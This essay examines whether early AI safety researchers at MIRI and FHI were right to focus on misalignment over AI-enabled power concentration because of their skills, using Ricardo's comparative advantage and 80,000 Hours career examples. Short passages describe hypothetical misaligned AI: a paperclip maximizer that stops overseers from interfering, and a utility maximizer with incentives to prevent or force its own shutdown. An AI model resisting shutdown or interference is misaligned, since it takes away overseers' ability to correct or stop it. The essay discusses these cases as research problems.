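# Comparative advantage as a reason for AI safety researchers to focus on misalignment

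## The early AI safety researchers and the argument from their skills

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Companies, universities, think tanks and government agencies now employ people to work on it, but between about 2000 and 2015 the field consisted of a few dozen people at most. Most had trained in mathematics, computer science or philosophy, and their work on AI mostly concerned the danger that a very capable system would pursue goals nobody had meant to give it. They spent much less time on political dangers, such as a small group using AI to take power. One reason people in the field have given for this choice is that their skills were in technical work. The reasoning comes from economics, where a person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone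 else would.

### Two institutes and about thirty people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute, the field's oldest organization, in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong after looking into how to make such a system friendly. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Malo Bourgon, the institute's chief executive, dates its change of direction to around 2003. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, the same year it cut back public outreach in favour of mathematical research. But it had wanted technical people long before then. In an April 2003 message recorded in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky called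 for "extremely bright programmers" and hoped to write a book on rationality that would attract them.

The other centre was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that its researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. At first FHI could pay only three researchers besides Bostrom, and much of their writing was about the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a major subject after 2009, when one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) outgrew the rest and became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. It did not launch a programme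 on AI governance until 2017.

These two institutes did almost all AI safety work in 2014, and *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts their combined spending that year at $1.75 million. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) gives each institute's annual budget as about $1 million.

Headcount is harder to estimate. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post with year-by-year estimates of the field's staff, originally implied about 50 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each the work of one full-time employee) for 2015. A reader who had been around at the time said he would have guessed at most 30 people, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. His model used each organization's current staff count for every year since its founding, so it included 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the same number as in 2025. The figure of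 30 people for the whole field in 2015 is one person's recollection, and it depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Still, it can't be off by much if the budgets are right, since $1.75 million would not have paid for many more.

The most common backgrounds were mathematics and programming. Armstrong has a doctorate in mathematics from Oxford. Benya Fallenstein, who joined MIRI's research team in 2014, studied mathematics in Vienna. MIRI's *Our Team* lists several colleagues with similar training, including Scott Garrabrant, who has a mathematics doctorate from UCLA, and Sam Eisenstat, who studied pure mathematics at Waterloo. Bourgon joined MIRI in 2012, straight after a master's degree in engineering. Outside the two institutes, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had written his thesis on detecting intruders in computer systems. Bostrom's doctorate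 was in philosophy, with a thesis on probability, and Sandberg's was in computational neuroscience.

There were exceptions. Yudkowsky is self-taught and has no degree. Robin Hanson, a research associate at FHI, is an economist. Katja Grace did graduate work in logic, but at MIRI she studied social and historical questions about AI. Carrick Flynn had a law degree from Yale. Sandberg quotes Bostrom as saying that Flynn began at FHI by volunteering for the lowest-level office tasks. Flynn was later part of its governance programme.

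Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, doesn't fit either description. As a teenager he decided against mathematics because he wanted to reform governments, and he went to Washington to study political science. He soon changed to economics, with computer science as a fallback, and later became a software engineer at Google. In mid-2013 he came to accept MIRI's view of AI. By December he had worked through much of the institute's course list and attended one of its workshops, and MIRI (2014) announced his hiring the following March. So a man with political ambitions and some training in economics became a mathematical researcher in well under a year.

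### Four terms

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells the standard example, which comes from Bostrom. Someone gives a superintelligent system the trivial goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that it could make more of them by converting the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. It also has a reason to stop its overseers from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

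AI-enabled power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain largely unchecked power over everyone else, requires no such accident. The systems may do exactly what the group asks. *Alignment is not all you need* describes a case in which the first developer of advanced AI turns that lead into permanent military, economic or political dominance. For instance, a ruler whose soldiers and police were obedient machines would depend much less on other people's consent.

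Technical alignment research is mathematical, conceptual or experimental work on making AI systems pursue intended goals. A good example is a 2015 paper on shutdown by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky. Suppose a system acts to maximize a numerical score, its utility, and its designers have to decide how much utility it gets when somebody presses its off switch. If that amount is less than the system expects from continuing to run, it has a reason to prevent the press, and if it is more, it has a reason to cause one. If the two amounts are equal, the system is indifferent, but Burden et al. explain that it then has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes, because it loses no utility by being switched off.

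Political and institutional work on AI covers policy research, lawmaking, advocacy, public communication and the design of institutions. MIRI itself now does this work, and since 2023 its policy goal has been an international agreement among major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

### How effective altruists choose a problem

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how people can do the most good with their time and money. It took shape in Oxford around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and Sandberg describes ideas passing in both directions between it and FHI. Effective altruists usually compare problems by scale (how much good a full solution would do), neglectedness (how few people or resources already go to the problem) and tractability, also called solvability (how much of the problem extra effort would solve). In 80,000 Hours'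 *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a career-advice charity, the three multiply together:

good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra person)

Personal fit, meaning how productive someone would be compared with others likely to take the job, comes in afterwards, when a particular person chooses. The guide scores everything on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten. Fit is worth up to four points, so someone who could lead a field gets a hundredfold bonus over someone with no relevant skills or motivation. That is as big as the gap in neglectedness between a problem with 1,000 full-time staff and one with 10. Fit can't outweigh the largest differences between problems, whose scores sometimes differ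 by a factor of 10,000, though 80,000 Hours thinks the real differences are smaller. The advice changes for people who coordinate as a group. They should first work out how to spread themselves over several problems, and each should then ask where their comparative advantage lies relative to the others.

### The argument in premises

MIRI (2013) used the economists' phrase about itself when it claimed a comparative advantage in "Friendly AI" research. Applied to the early field as a whole, and to the choice between misalignment and political risks, the argument runs like this:

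1. The people in the early field are relatively better at technical work than at political and institutional work.
2. The world needs technical alignment research.
3. Other people can do the political and institutional work.
4. So the people in the early field should work on misalignment.

The argument goes from what certain people are good at to a problem they should work on. It has two steps, which are easy to mistake for one.

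One step in the argument infers a role from a person's skills. A skilled logician who is a poor public speaker should probably do research rather than lobby legislators. This is fairly ordinary career advice, and it doesn't yet give a reason to research any particular topic.

Skill is a much weaker guide in the other step, from the role to a problem, because people can do both technical and political work on either misalignment or power concentration. MIRI's campaign for an international halt is political work on misalignment. A programmer worried about power concentration could test whether a model has a hidden loyalty to the head of the company that built it. Mathematicians can work on political questions too. Sandberg mentions a model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which a winner-takes-all contest may push competitors to put speed ahead of caution. 80,000 Hours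 illustrate the general point with global health, which people can tackle through fieldwork in poor countries, biomedical research or politics.

To close the gap, a defender of the argument must also claim that misalignment offers technical people much more to do than power concentration does. That was plausible around 2013. Misalignment included problems that a mathematician could work on, such as what MIRI called the Löbian obstacle. The logician Martin Löb proved a theorem which implies that a consistent system that reasons by formal proof cannot show in general that whatever it proves is true, so it has trouble justifying its trust in a successor that reasons the same way. It is hard to think of a problem about power concentration that anyone had stated as precisely at the time. But this claim is about the two problems, so someone could accept everything the argument says about people's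 skills and still reject it. The problems' relative importance also matters. If power concentration were a thousand times more pressing, even the full hundredfold bonus for fit would not make up the difference.

People also dispute the premises themselves, some much more than others.

Whether these researchers were relatively better at technical work depends on the comparison group. Nearly all of them look like natural mathematicians next to the general public, but some must have had their comparative advantage in something else when compared with one another. It also depends on when one measures, since some of the skill came after the decision to work on AI, as Soares's half-year of textbooks suggests. The question remains open within MIRI. When the institute put policy and communications ahead of research, Lisa Thiergart, its research manager, recorded her dissent in a footnote to Bourgon's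 update. She agreed that MIRI could help with regulation in the short term, but thought that research was "our greater comparative advantage" over the medium to long term.

Few people in these debates deny that the world needs some technical alignment research, but there is disagreement about how much it can achieve. Bourgon writes that MIRI thinks it very unlikely that the field will make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, while a commenter on Bourgon's post thought a solution within ten years quite possible. Another worry is that even if the research succeeds, a system that reliably does what its operators want would not protect against operators who want to rule everyone else, and might help them do it.

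The claim that others can do the political work is the most contested, partly because it is easy to assume that people who can do the work will do it. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, considered a version of this question in his 2013 post *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* He set out a hopeful argument, whose structure he credited to Shulman, that visible signs will probably come before advanced AI, that these signs will lead governments and companies to take safety measures, and that the measures will be enough. Muehlhauser did not find this very comforting. He thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that no visible signs would come, he expected the measures to fall short, and he noted that elites often fail to act even with plenty of warning.

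## When comparative advantage is a reason to specialize

Comparative advantage comes from the theory of international trade, where it explains why a country can gain by importing goods that it could make with less labour than the exporter uses. In the classic example, from *On Foreign Trade*, David Ricardo (1817) supposed that a certain amount of cloth takes 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, and that a certain amount of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, since it needs fewer people to make either.

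Trade depends on opportunity cost, which is how much of one good a country gives up to make another. The 120 men who make a unit of wine in England could have made 1.2 units of cloth instead, while the 80 men who make one in Portugal could have made only 0.89. Portugal therefore gives up less cloth to make wine, and England gives up less wine to make cloth (0.83 units against 1.13). If each country makes one unit of each good, the four units take 390 men. If England makes both units of cloth and Portugal both units of wine, they take 360. By swapping one unit of cloth for one of wine, England saves the labour of 20 men and Portugal saves 10, although Portugal is better at making both goods.

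Ricardo applied the same reasoning to individuals in a footnote. In his example, one man is a fifth better than another at making hats and a third better at making shoes. To make the same number of shoes, the better man gives up only 0.9 of a hat for every hat the other man gives up, so the better man should make the shoes. Econlib's *Comparative Advantage* applies the idea to housework, where someone who cooks much worse than a friend but cleans only a little worse should do the cleaning. Someone who is worse at every task can still have a comparative advantage in one of them. Two people have no comparative advantage over each other only if their opportunity costs are exactly the same.

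Comparative advantage can be a reason for alignment researchers to specialize even though they don't trade their work with lobbyists. *Comparative advantage is not about trade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of someone who orders workers on several islands to grow bananas or to build things. Even if no one buys or sells anything, that person should give each job to whoever gives up the least other output to do it.

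Ricardo could assume that people wanted both cloth and wine. If nobody had wanted cloth, England's comparative advantage in cloth would have been no reason to make any.

### Carlie and Dave

Demand is harder to take for granted when people choose careers. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, a 2018 article by the charity's co-founder Benjamin Todd, begins with a case where comparative advantage makes no difference. Carlie and Dave can each do research or outreach, and the table gives the impact each would have in each role.

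| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If either job has room for both of them, and their impacts simply add up, both should do outreach. That gives 11 units, compared with 8 if only Dave does research, 6 if only Carlie does, and 3 if they both do. Each can ignore the other's choice and take the job in which they would do more good.

Now suppose there is room for only one researcher and one outreach worker, so a second person in either job adds nothing. This is an extreme case of diminishing returns, where each extra worker is worth less than the one before. Sending Carlie to outreach and Dave to research gives 7 + 1 = 8 units, and the reverse gives 2 + 4 = 6. So Dave should do research, even though he is worse at it than Carlie and would produce more in outreach. Doing research instead of outreach lowers his output by only 3 units, while it would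 lower Carlie's by 5.

Judged by personal fit, however, Dave is better suited to outreach, where he is 57 percent as productive as Carlie, than to research, where he is half as productive.

80,000 Hours' test differs from Ricardo's, which compares costs per unit. For each unit of research, Carlie gives up 3.5 units of outreach and Dave gives up 4, so Carlie has the comparative advantage in research on Ricardo's test. The total each person loses by switching is what matters when there is one whole job of each kind and the results add up, while the ratio matters when the results multiply.

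Results may multiply when two kinds of work are complementary, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. 80,000 Hours gives the example of events and marketing. No one comes to an event they haven't heard of, and marketing is useless without an event. If the value of Carlie and Dave's work is research × outreach, then putting Dave in research gives 7 × 1 = 7 and putting Carlie there gives 2 × 4 = 8, so the assignment flips. The conflict disappears in the article's appendix, where Dave's outreach figure is 3 instead of 4 and both tests send him to research. The figures are invented, but they show that knowing exactly how good two people are at two jobs may not be enough to decide who should do which, because the answer also depends on how the two kinds of work combine.

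Another of the article's examples shows complementarity on a larger scale, using new figures. A community has 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. Each Carlie can either produce 3 units of value by working directly on a problem or earn $4 to donate. Each Dave can either produce 1 unit or earn $2. Employing a direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn money, their $60 pays for all the Carlies to do direct work, which produces 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn money instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves to do direct work, which produces only 60 units. So the Daves should donate, even though each Carlie could donate twice as much.

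All of this changes if returns increase, so that each extra worker adds more than the last. In the appendix's example, value is research squared plus outreach squared. Putting both people in outreach gives 100, while splitting them gives at most 50. A small research field could plausibly have increasing returns for a while, if its members need each other's criticism and build on each other's results. It would then make sense for everyone to work on the same thing, but because of increasing returns, not anyone's comparative advantage.

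### Responding to each other without prices

80,000 Hours add two more conditions. One is that people must respond to each other's choices. If Dave is going to do outreach no matter what, and there is room for only one person, Carlie would achieve nothing by joining him. She should take the research job and its 2 units, even though the best plan had her in outreach. How responsive a group is depends on whether people hear what it needs, act on what they hear, and roughly agree about what is worth doing.

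The other condition is a mismatch between the skills a community has and the skills it needs. Suppose a community needs equal numbers of researchers and operations staff. If half its members are best at each, everyone can do what they are best at. But if 70 percent are best at research, some of them should go into operations. Similarly, mathematicians and programmers held most of the jobs in the early AI safety field, but this was a mismatch only if the field needed a good deal of other work.

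*How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?* (Todd, 2017) describes a real decision that met all the conditions. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and a colleague called Matt were both considering working there. The charity needed money, but only one chief executive. Todd looked better suited to running it and Matt could earn more elsewhere, so Todd took the job and Matt became one of its largest early donors.

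Two people who know each other can decide who does what by talking, but thousands of strangers can't, and markets solve this problem with prices. In another of Ricardo's examples, cloth that costs £45 in England sells for £50 in Portugal, and wine that costs £45 in Portugal sells for £50 in England. A merchant can see that trading either one would make £5, without knowing how many workers it takes to produce. If people want more wine, its price rises and more people make it.

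Charities pay salaries, but 80,000 Hours point out that pay doesn't match the social value of the work, so a person can't find the most useful job by looking for the best-paid one. Even if the world urgently needed more political work on AI, pay for it wouldn't automatically rise.

A charity can sometimes build its own price system. Feeding America distributes donated food to more than two hundred food banks across the United States, and it used to offer each load to whichever food bank was next in line. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) explains that the food bank at the top of the list might not need or want the load. In 2005, the charity switched to an auction in which food banks bid for truckloads with an invented currency called shares (Prendergast 2017, *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*). The auction was still running twice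 a day in late 2025. It works because a food bank knows what it is short of and can bid for it. It is much less clear who would bid for alignment research or political work, since most of the people who would benefit from either can't bid, and many of them don't exist yet.

A cruder substitute, suggested by 80,000 Hours, is to ask an employer how large a yearly donation it would accept in place of a particular applicant, which puts a rough price on that person's work. Rejections are also informative. A software engineer commented on *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* (2022), a post by someone who hires for the Centre for Effective Altruism, that they had had little luck applying for engineering jobs at effective altruist organizations but kept winning small prizes in the movement's writing contests. The engineer still felt more skilled at engineering, but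 wondered whether their comparative advantage lay elsewhere because the movement already had so many strong engineers.

### An illustration with ten technical people

The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. A field has ten technical people. In a year, each can produce either 4 units of alignment work or 1 unit of political work. Outsiders can't do alignment work, but they produce P₀ units of political work whatever the field does. The two kinds of work are complementary, and their combined value is the square root of (alignment × political). If k of the ten people move into politics, then

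value = √(4(10 − k)(P₀ + k))

If outsiders do no political work (P₀ = 0) and all ten people stay in alignment, the value is zero because their research has no political work to combine with. Moving one person to political work raises the value to 6, and moving five raises it to 10, the maximum for this case. If outsiders produce 3 units, the value is 11 with nobody moving and peaks at 13 when three or four people move. If they produce 10 units, the value is 20 with nobody moving, and every move lowers it. In general, the best k is (10 − P₀)/2, rounded either way if it isn't a whole number, and it is zero once P₀ reaches 10.

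The figure 4 doesn't change which option is best, because it doubles the value of every option (√4 = 2). Even if each of these people were a hundred times better at alignment than at politics, half of them should still go into politics when nobody else is doing it.

The technical people's skill at politics affects how many of them should move only when outsiders are also doing political work. If each technical person could produce only half a unit of political work, the best number to move when P₀ is 3 would fall to two. When P₀ is 0, it would still be five, because their political work, though poor, would be all there was.

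All ten people have a comparative advantage in alignment relative to the outsiders, but not relative to one another, because they are identical. Up to half of them should still work on politics, depending mostly on how much political work other people are doing.

The formula partly builds in its conclusion, because it makes alignment research worthless unless somebody does political work. That is surely too strong, since a method for making systems safer could do some good even if no government acted. The opposite assumption is just as strong. It treats every unit of either kind as worth the same, so the value is the sum 4(10 − k) + P₀ + k. Each person who moves then gives up 4 units to produce 1, and nobody should ever move. An intermediate assumption is that each kind of work has diminishing returns but neither depends on the other, so the value is √alignment + √political. The table gives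 the best number of people to move in each case.

| How the two kinds of work combine | P₀ = 0 | P₀ = 3 | P₀ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum of equal units | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Square root of the product | 5 | 3 or 4 | 0 |

With the sum of square roots, the figure 4 does affect how many people should move. If the ten people were equally good at both kinds of work, five of them, rather than two, should move when P₀ is 0. So a defender of the skills argument could accept diminishing returns instead of the simple sum, and still say that technical people are so much better at technical work that all of them should stay in it if others do a modest amount of political work. But they can't reach that conclusion from the skills alone.

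The model also holds P₀ fixed. If one outsider gave up political work for every technical person who took it up, moving would achieve nothing. If someone who moved early drew in others, one or two moves could be worth more than the formula implies.

Comparative advantage can determine who should do which job, but not how much of each job the world needs. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* makes the same point in terms of supply and demand. Its example is someone who concludes that they should keep optimizing their company's obscure database because they are the best in the world at it. They have considered only what they can supply, when the world may have more use for a mediocre graphic designer at a good charity.

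Another comment on that post quotes an example from Gregory Mankiw's economics textbook that depends on demand, though this is easy to miss. The basketball player LeBron James can mow his lawn in two hours, but he could earn $30,000 in that time by filming a commercial. His neighbour Kaitlyn would need four hours and could earn $50 in that time at McDonald's. Kaitlyn should mow the lawn because she gives up less. But James gives up $30,000 only because a company wants the commercial, and without that demand he might as well mow the lawn himself.

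Once a field has decided that it needs three people in politics, it should choose them by comparative advantage. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* describes a startup whose founders are all excellent engineers and only average at everything else. The startup needs one person each in engineering, sales and management, so the sales and management jobs should go to the founders who are best at them relative to their engineering. In the early AI safety field, the obvious candidates for political work would have been people with training in economics, law or political science, like Robin Hanson, Carrick Flynn and Nate Soares, even if one of them was also a very good mathematician.

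### Hiring someone else

A field with money can hire people who are better at political work, so its technical people don't have to do it. Suppose the field in the illustration can replace a technical person with a political specialist who earns the same salary and produces 3 units of political work a year. When P₀ is 0, the best number of political jobs is still five, but the value rises from 10 to 17.3. When P₀ is 3, the best number increases to four or five, and the value rises from 13 to 19.

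When P₀ is 10, no technical person should move into politics, because one more unit of political work isn't worth 4 units of alignment. But a specialist produces three units for the same salary, and three units are worth it. The field does best by giving three of its ten salaries to political specialists, which raises the value from 20 to about 23. So a group of mathematicians could be making a mistake by spending nothing on politics, even if they are right not to do political work themselves.

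Ricardo made a similar point about England and Portugal. If English capitalists could freely move their capital and workers to Portugal, he wrote, they would profit from making both the wine and the cloth there. Comparative advantage mattered only because capital tended to stay in its home country, partly because owners felt insecure about money they couldn't supervise.

Charities have a version of this worry. 80,000 Hours reports that it is hard to find existing specialists who share the effective altruism community's outlook, particularly in policy, and that a newcomer can take several years to become a trusted member. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. An employer can't check everything an employee does, so even a small difference in their aims can lead the employee to do something quite different from what the employer wanted. The problem is bigger in research or management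 than in selling apples, because the quality of the work is harder to judge. It is presumably bad in lobbying too, where a mathematician may not be able to tell whether a skilled lobbyist is pressing for the right law. In the illustration, a specialist who spends two-thirds of the year on something the field doesn't care about is no better than a technical person who has switched.

### Compared with whom?

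Changing the comparison group can reverse someone's comparative advantage. In another invented example, a programmer could produce 4 units of technical work or 2 units of political work in a year. A typical member of the public could produce 1 unit of technical work or 2 of political work, and a typical AI safety researcher could produce 8 or 2. For each unit of political work, the member of the public gives up half a unit of technical work, the programmer gives up 2 and the researcher gives up 4. The programmer should therefore do technical work when compared with the public, but political work when compared with the other researchers.

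This mistake is easy to make in effective altruism because its members have an unusual mix of skills. In 2018, 80,000 Hours had the impression that mathematics, software engineering and philosophy were common skills in the community, and that people who could run an organization's operations were scarce. Todd often heard people reason that they should do research because they were good at analysis. That doesn't follow if most of the other people who might do research are also good at analysis and few of them can do outreach. Measuring personal fit doesn't correct the error, because it compares people with those who normally take a job. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends also measuring relative fit, which compares them with others in the community.

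Ben Kuhn, in *Some stories about comparative advantage* (2014), recalls a reception at which someone described the members of his effective altruism group as "all different kinds" of people, and then listed mathematicians, economists, philosophers and computer scientists. Kuhn thought these were basically all the same kind of person. He also thought that people like this had talked themselves out of reaching anyone else. Each member asked whether they would be better at outreach than other effective altruists, pictured the most sociable people they knew, and left the job to them. But the movement had hardly any people that sociable, so almost nobody did it. (Brian Tomasik replied in the comments that he could think of several extroverts in the movement. Kuhn agreed that there were some, but still thought outreach got too little effort.)

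Kuhn suspected that the same thing was happening at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was trying to fill five jobs and offering $1,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. He argued that if the movement's most central organization couldn't hire because so many people were following their comparative advantage, at least some of them must have been wrong about what it was. This is some evidence for his view, but there are other explanations. One commenter pointed out that the Centre was recruiting from people who could earn a lot elsewhere and who approved of earning money to give away.

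People can also compare themselves with too narrow a group. Someone whose friends are all gifted mathematicians may conclude that mathematics isn't their strength, even though they are far better at it than almost anyone else who might do the work. For this reason, 80,000 Hours recommends relying on surveys of the whole community rather than impressions of one's friends.

The right comparison group is whoever would take the jobs. 80,000 Hours suggest that someone in several communities weight each one by how far it shares their aims and responds to their choices. So a technical researcher can't work out their comparative advantage without asking who else will do the political work. If capable lawyers and officials will do it, the researcher can reasonably make the comparison with them, and will nearly always find that their own advantage is in technical work. If no one outside technical research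 will do it, the relevant comparison is with other technical researchers.

The group will also change over a researcher's career. 80,000 Hours expected the community to become more like the general population as it grew, which is a reason to favour skills that are rare in the population over skills that are currently rare in the community. For example, a logician who retrained as a lobbyist because the field had none might find ten years later that the field had plenty of better lobbyists and too few logicians.

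## The case for leaving politics to others

When MIRI gave up most of its public outreach in 2013, its staff had a fair idea of who would do that work instead. The institute had been doing research, offering rationality training and running an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit. It moved the training into a separate organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University acquired the Summit. Then in April, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI announced that it would do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI, its name for an AI that has humane values and keeps them as it improves itself.

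### MIRI's reasons in 2013

MIRI wasn't sure that more outreach would achieve much, and it thought other people were better placed to do it. FHI had recently increased its outreach at Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was beginning to do the same at Cambridge. Both benefited from the prestige of their universities, which MIRI couldn't match.

Choosing between kinds of research was harder. The kind closest to policy research was what MIRI called strategic research, which studied how technologies will develop and which interventions would help. MIRI believed that more good strategic research would be very valuable. Shulman was going to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had already spent most of January to March on it. Even so, MIRI gave it only a minority of the research budget.

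This was partly because good strategic research was hard to buy. Very few people had the knowledge and analytical ability to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had written up most of the existing analysis clearly. MIRI could have written some of it up, since part of it was in its own researchers' heads.

Mathematics also attracted academics' attention more easily than strategic research on AI did. Strategic research crosses several disciplines, involves a lot of speculation and rests on assumptions that other academics may not share, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal. A mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without accepting any of this. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics), commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI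 posting it on its blog. His comment is good evidence that the mathematics was interesting, but much weaker evidence that solving the problem would make AI safer. Someone who works on a problem for its own sake may not notice if it turns out not to matter for safety.

MIRI also argued that it had a comparative advantage in technical research. It said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of Friendly AI theory, and that its workshops had made it a hub for such research. Taken alone, this supports a claim of absolute advantage, because it leaves out what MIRI would give up by focusing on research. The point about prestige partly addresses this. If Oxford and Cambridge could achieve far more with an hour of outreach than MIRI could, and hardly anyone else was working on Friendly AI mathematics, then MIRI gave up relatively little by leaving outreach to them.

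All of these comparisons are with outreach or other research. MIRI did not discuss lobbying, legislation or the danger of a small group using AI to take power, so its reasons apply to political work only to the extent that such work resembles outreach and strategic research.

### Why mathematics and not philosophy

MIRI also split Friendly AI research into philosophy problems and mathematics problems. The philosophy problems were so confusing that nobody could yet state them precisely. One was how to extrapolate human values, which roughly means working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. The Löbian obstacle was a mathematics problem because MIRI could state it exactly. MIRI hoped that the philosophy problems would eventually become mathematics problems, as had happened with "information", which was a vague everyday notion until Claude Shannon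 showed in 1948 how to measure it.

In 2013, MIRI put mathematics ahead of philosophy because good philosophy was hard to buy and got less academic traction, two reasons it had also given against strategic research. Progress in mathematics also looked cheap. MIRI's first research workshop, in November 2012, had only four participants but led to a new probabilistic logic that offered a way around a famous limit on what formal languages can express about their own truth. MIRI expected further workshops to cost about $5,000 each.

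Skill seems to have mattered little to this choice. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had both written papers that MIRI classed as Friendly AI philosophy, so the institute already had people who could do that work. It chose mathematics because it expected to make progress there. This choice is risky because the problems people can state precisely may not be the ones that matter most. An AI that could justify its trust in its successors would still be dangerous if nobody had worked out what it should value.

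### The division of labour in 2014

By June 2014, MIRI thought the plan was working. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most outreach to FHI, CSER, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The three institutes had made good use of their university connections and impressive advisory boards, and Russell had been talking to researchers at AI conferences. MIRI, which was already writing a technical research agenda, had heard that AI researchers were now asking what the agenda was and what they and their students could do about it.

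If this is right, outreach and technical research each made the other more useful, because people had started asking for a research agenda and Russell's conversations had one to point to. The evidence is second-hand, though. MIRI was repeating what it had heard and gave no names or numbers. The evidence is also about the opinions of AI researchers, who are a very different audience from legislators.

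MIRI planned a less complete handover of strategic research. It would leave most of that work to FHI, and to CSER and FLI "if they hire researchers", so part of the division of labour depended on future hiring.

MIRI also reported that the people who had contributed most to its research had read Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, and that the essays seemed to help them contribute. This makes his comparative advantage harder to judge. He may have been the best person in the world at Friendly AI theory, but he was also an unusually effective writer for a general audience, and working on theorems left him less time to write.

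MIRI based its confidence largely on its own research. It reported progress on many fronts, did not "remotely feel" that it had exhausted what more researchers could achieve, and concluded that the agenda was "highly tractable". But it was in a poor position to judge tractability, because a year of new results shows that a research programme is productive, not how far it is from a safe AI system.

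### How much outreach does a technical plan need?

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had explained their thinking more bluntly in October 2013 to three people who doubted it: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

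Yudkowsky thought MIRI should do the research itself because "civilization doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own", and he didn't expect that to change. He had never had much hope of approaching a careless AI project decades later and handing it results that would make its system safe, since a project would have to take the danger very seriously from the start. So he wanted to gather people who would do the research rather than influence somebody else.

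Muehlhauser had more reasons, and held each less firmly. He argued from neglectedness that "we need to start making technical progress since no one else will". He also expected that trying to design a safe system would teach him things about strategy that nobody could learn by reflection alone, such as how much more work it takes to build a Friendly AI than one that is nearly friendly and turns out worse than a paperclip maximizer. And he thought technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategic ones did, and that these people could then think about strategy as well. He was already getting some workshop participants to join a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. So even someone who cared mainly about strategy might have reason to begin with mathematics.

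Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. He said that people have different relevant abilities, and that it was too simple to talk of attracting the most intelligent ones. MIRI's claim of comparative advantage depended on this point, and neither side had much evidence about it in 2013.

Steinhardt also saw a trade-off between technical work and outreach. The more technical safety research people do, the later in a system's development someone can add safety to it. Building safety in from the beginning requires less technical research but much more outreach, because researchers must persuade developers before the design is fixed. Yudkowsky thought it very hard to add safety to a powerful system whose overall design had ignored it. By Steinhardt's reasoning, Yudkowsky therefore needed outreach more than most people did, unless the first powerful AI came from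 people who already agreed with him.

### Plans for everyone, for a majority and for a small group

Yudkowsky (2008) had already argued for planning on that basis in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because a single person or small group can ruin it. A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large existing group, such as a country's legislature, its voters or the member states of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to accomplish a particular task.

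He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable, although people kept proposing them. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but only after decades of work and with some luck. They look easier than they are because most movements achieve nothing and historians write about the exceptions. He told readers not to attempt one unless they would devote their whole lives to it, and warned that one life wouldn't be enough. A local strategy might need $100 million, which is hard to raise but far easier than changing politics across the world.

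The local plan would take fewer resources, but it could work only under particular assumptions. Suppose that the first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to improve itself very quickly, could exterminate humanity if it was unfriendly, and could prevent any later AI from doing so if it was friendly. Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect. Laws that made most developers careful would not be enough, because a careless one might pass the threshold first. But if a small group made that first AI friendly, it would have solved the problem for everyone else.

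The majoritarian plan, by contrast, could work only if the first AI can't do catastrophic damage by itself and many friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones. Governments could then require researchers to publish their safety plans, or penalize those whose systems cause harm. Yudkowsky didn't think people could choose whether these conditions held, any more than they could choose the speed of light.

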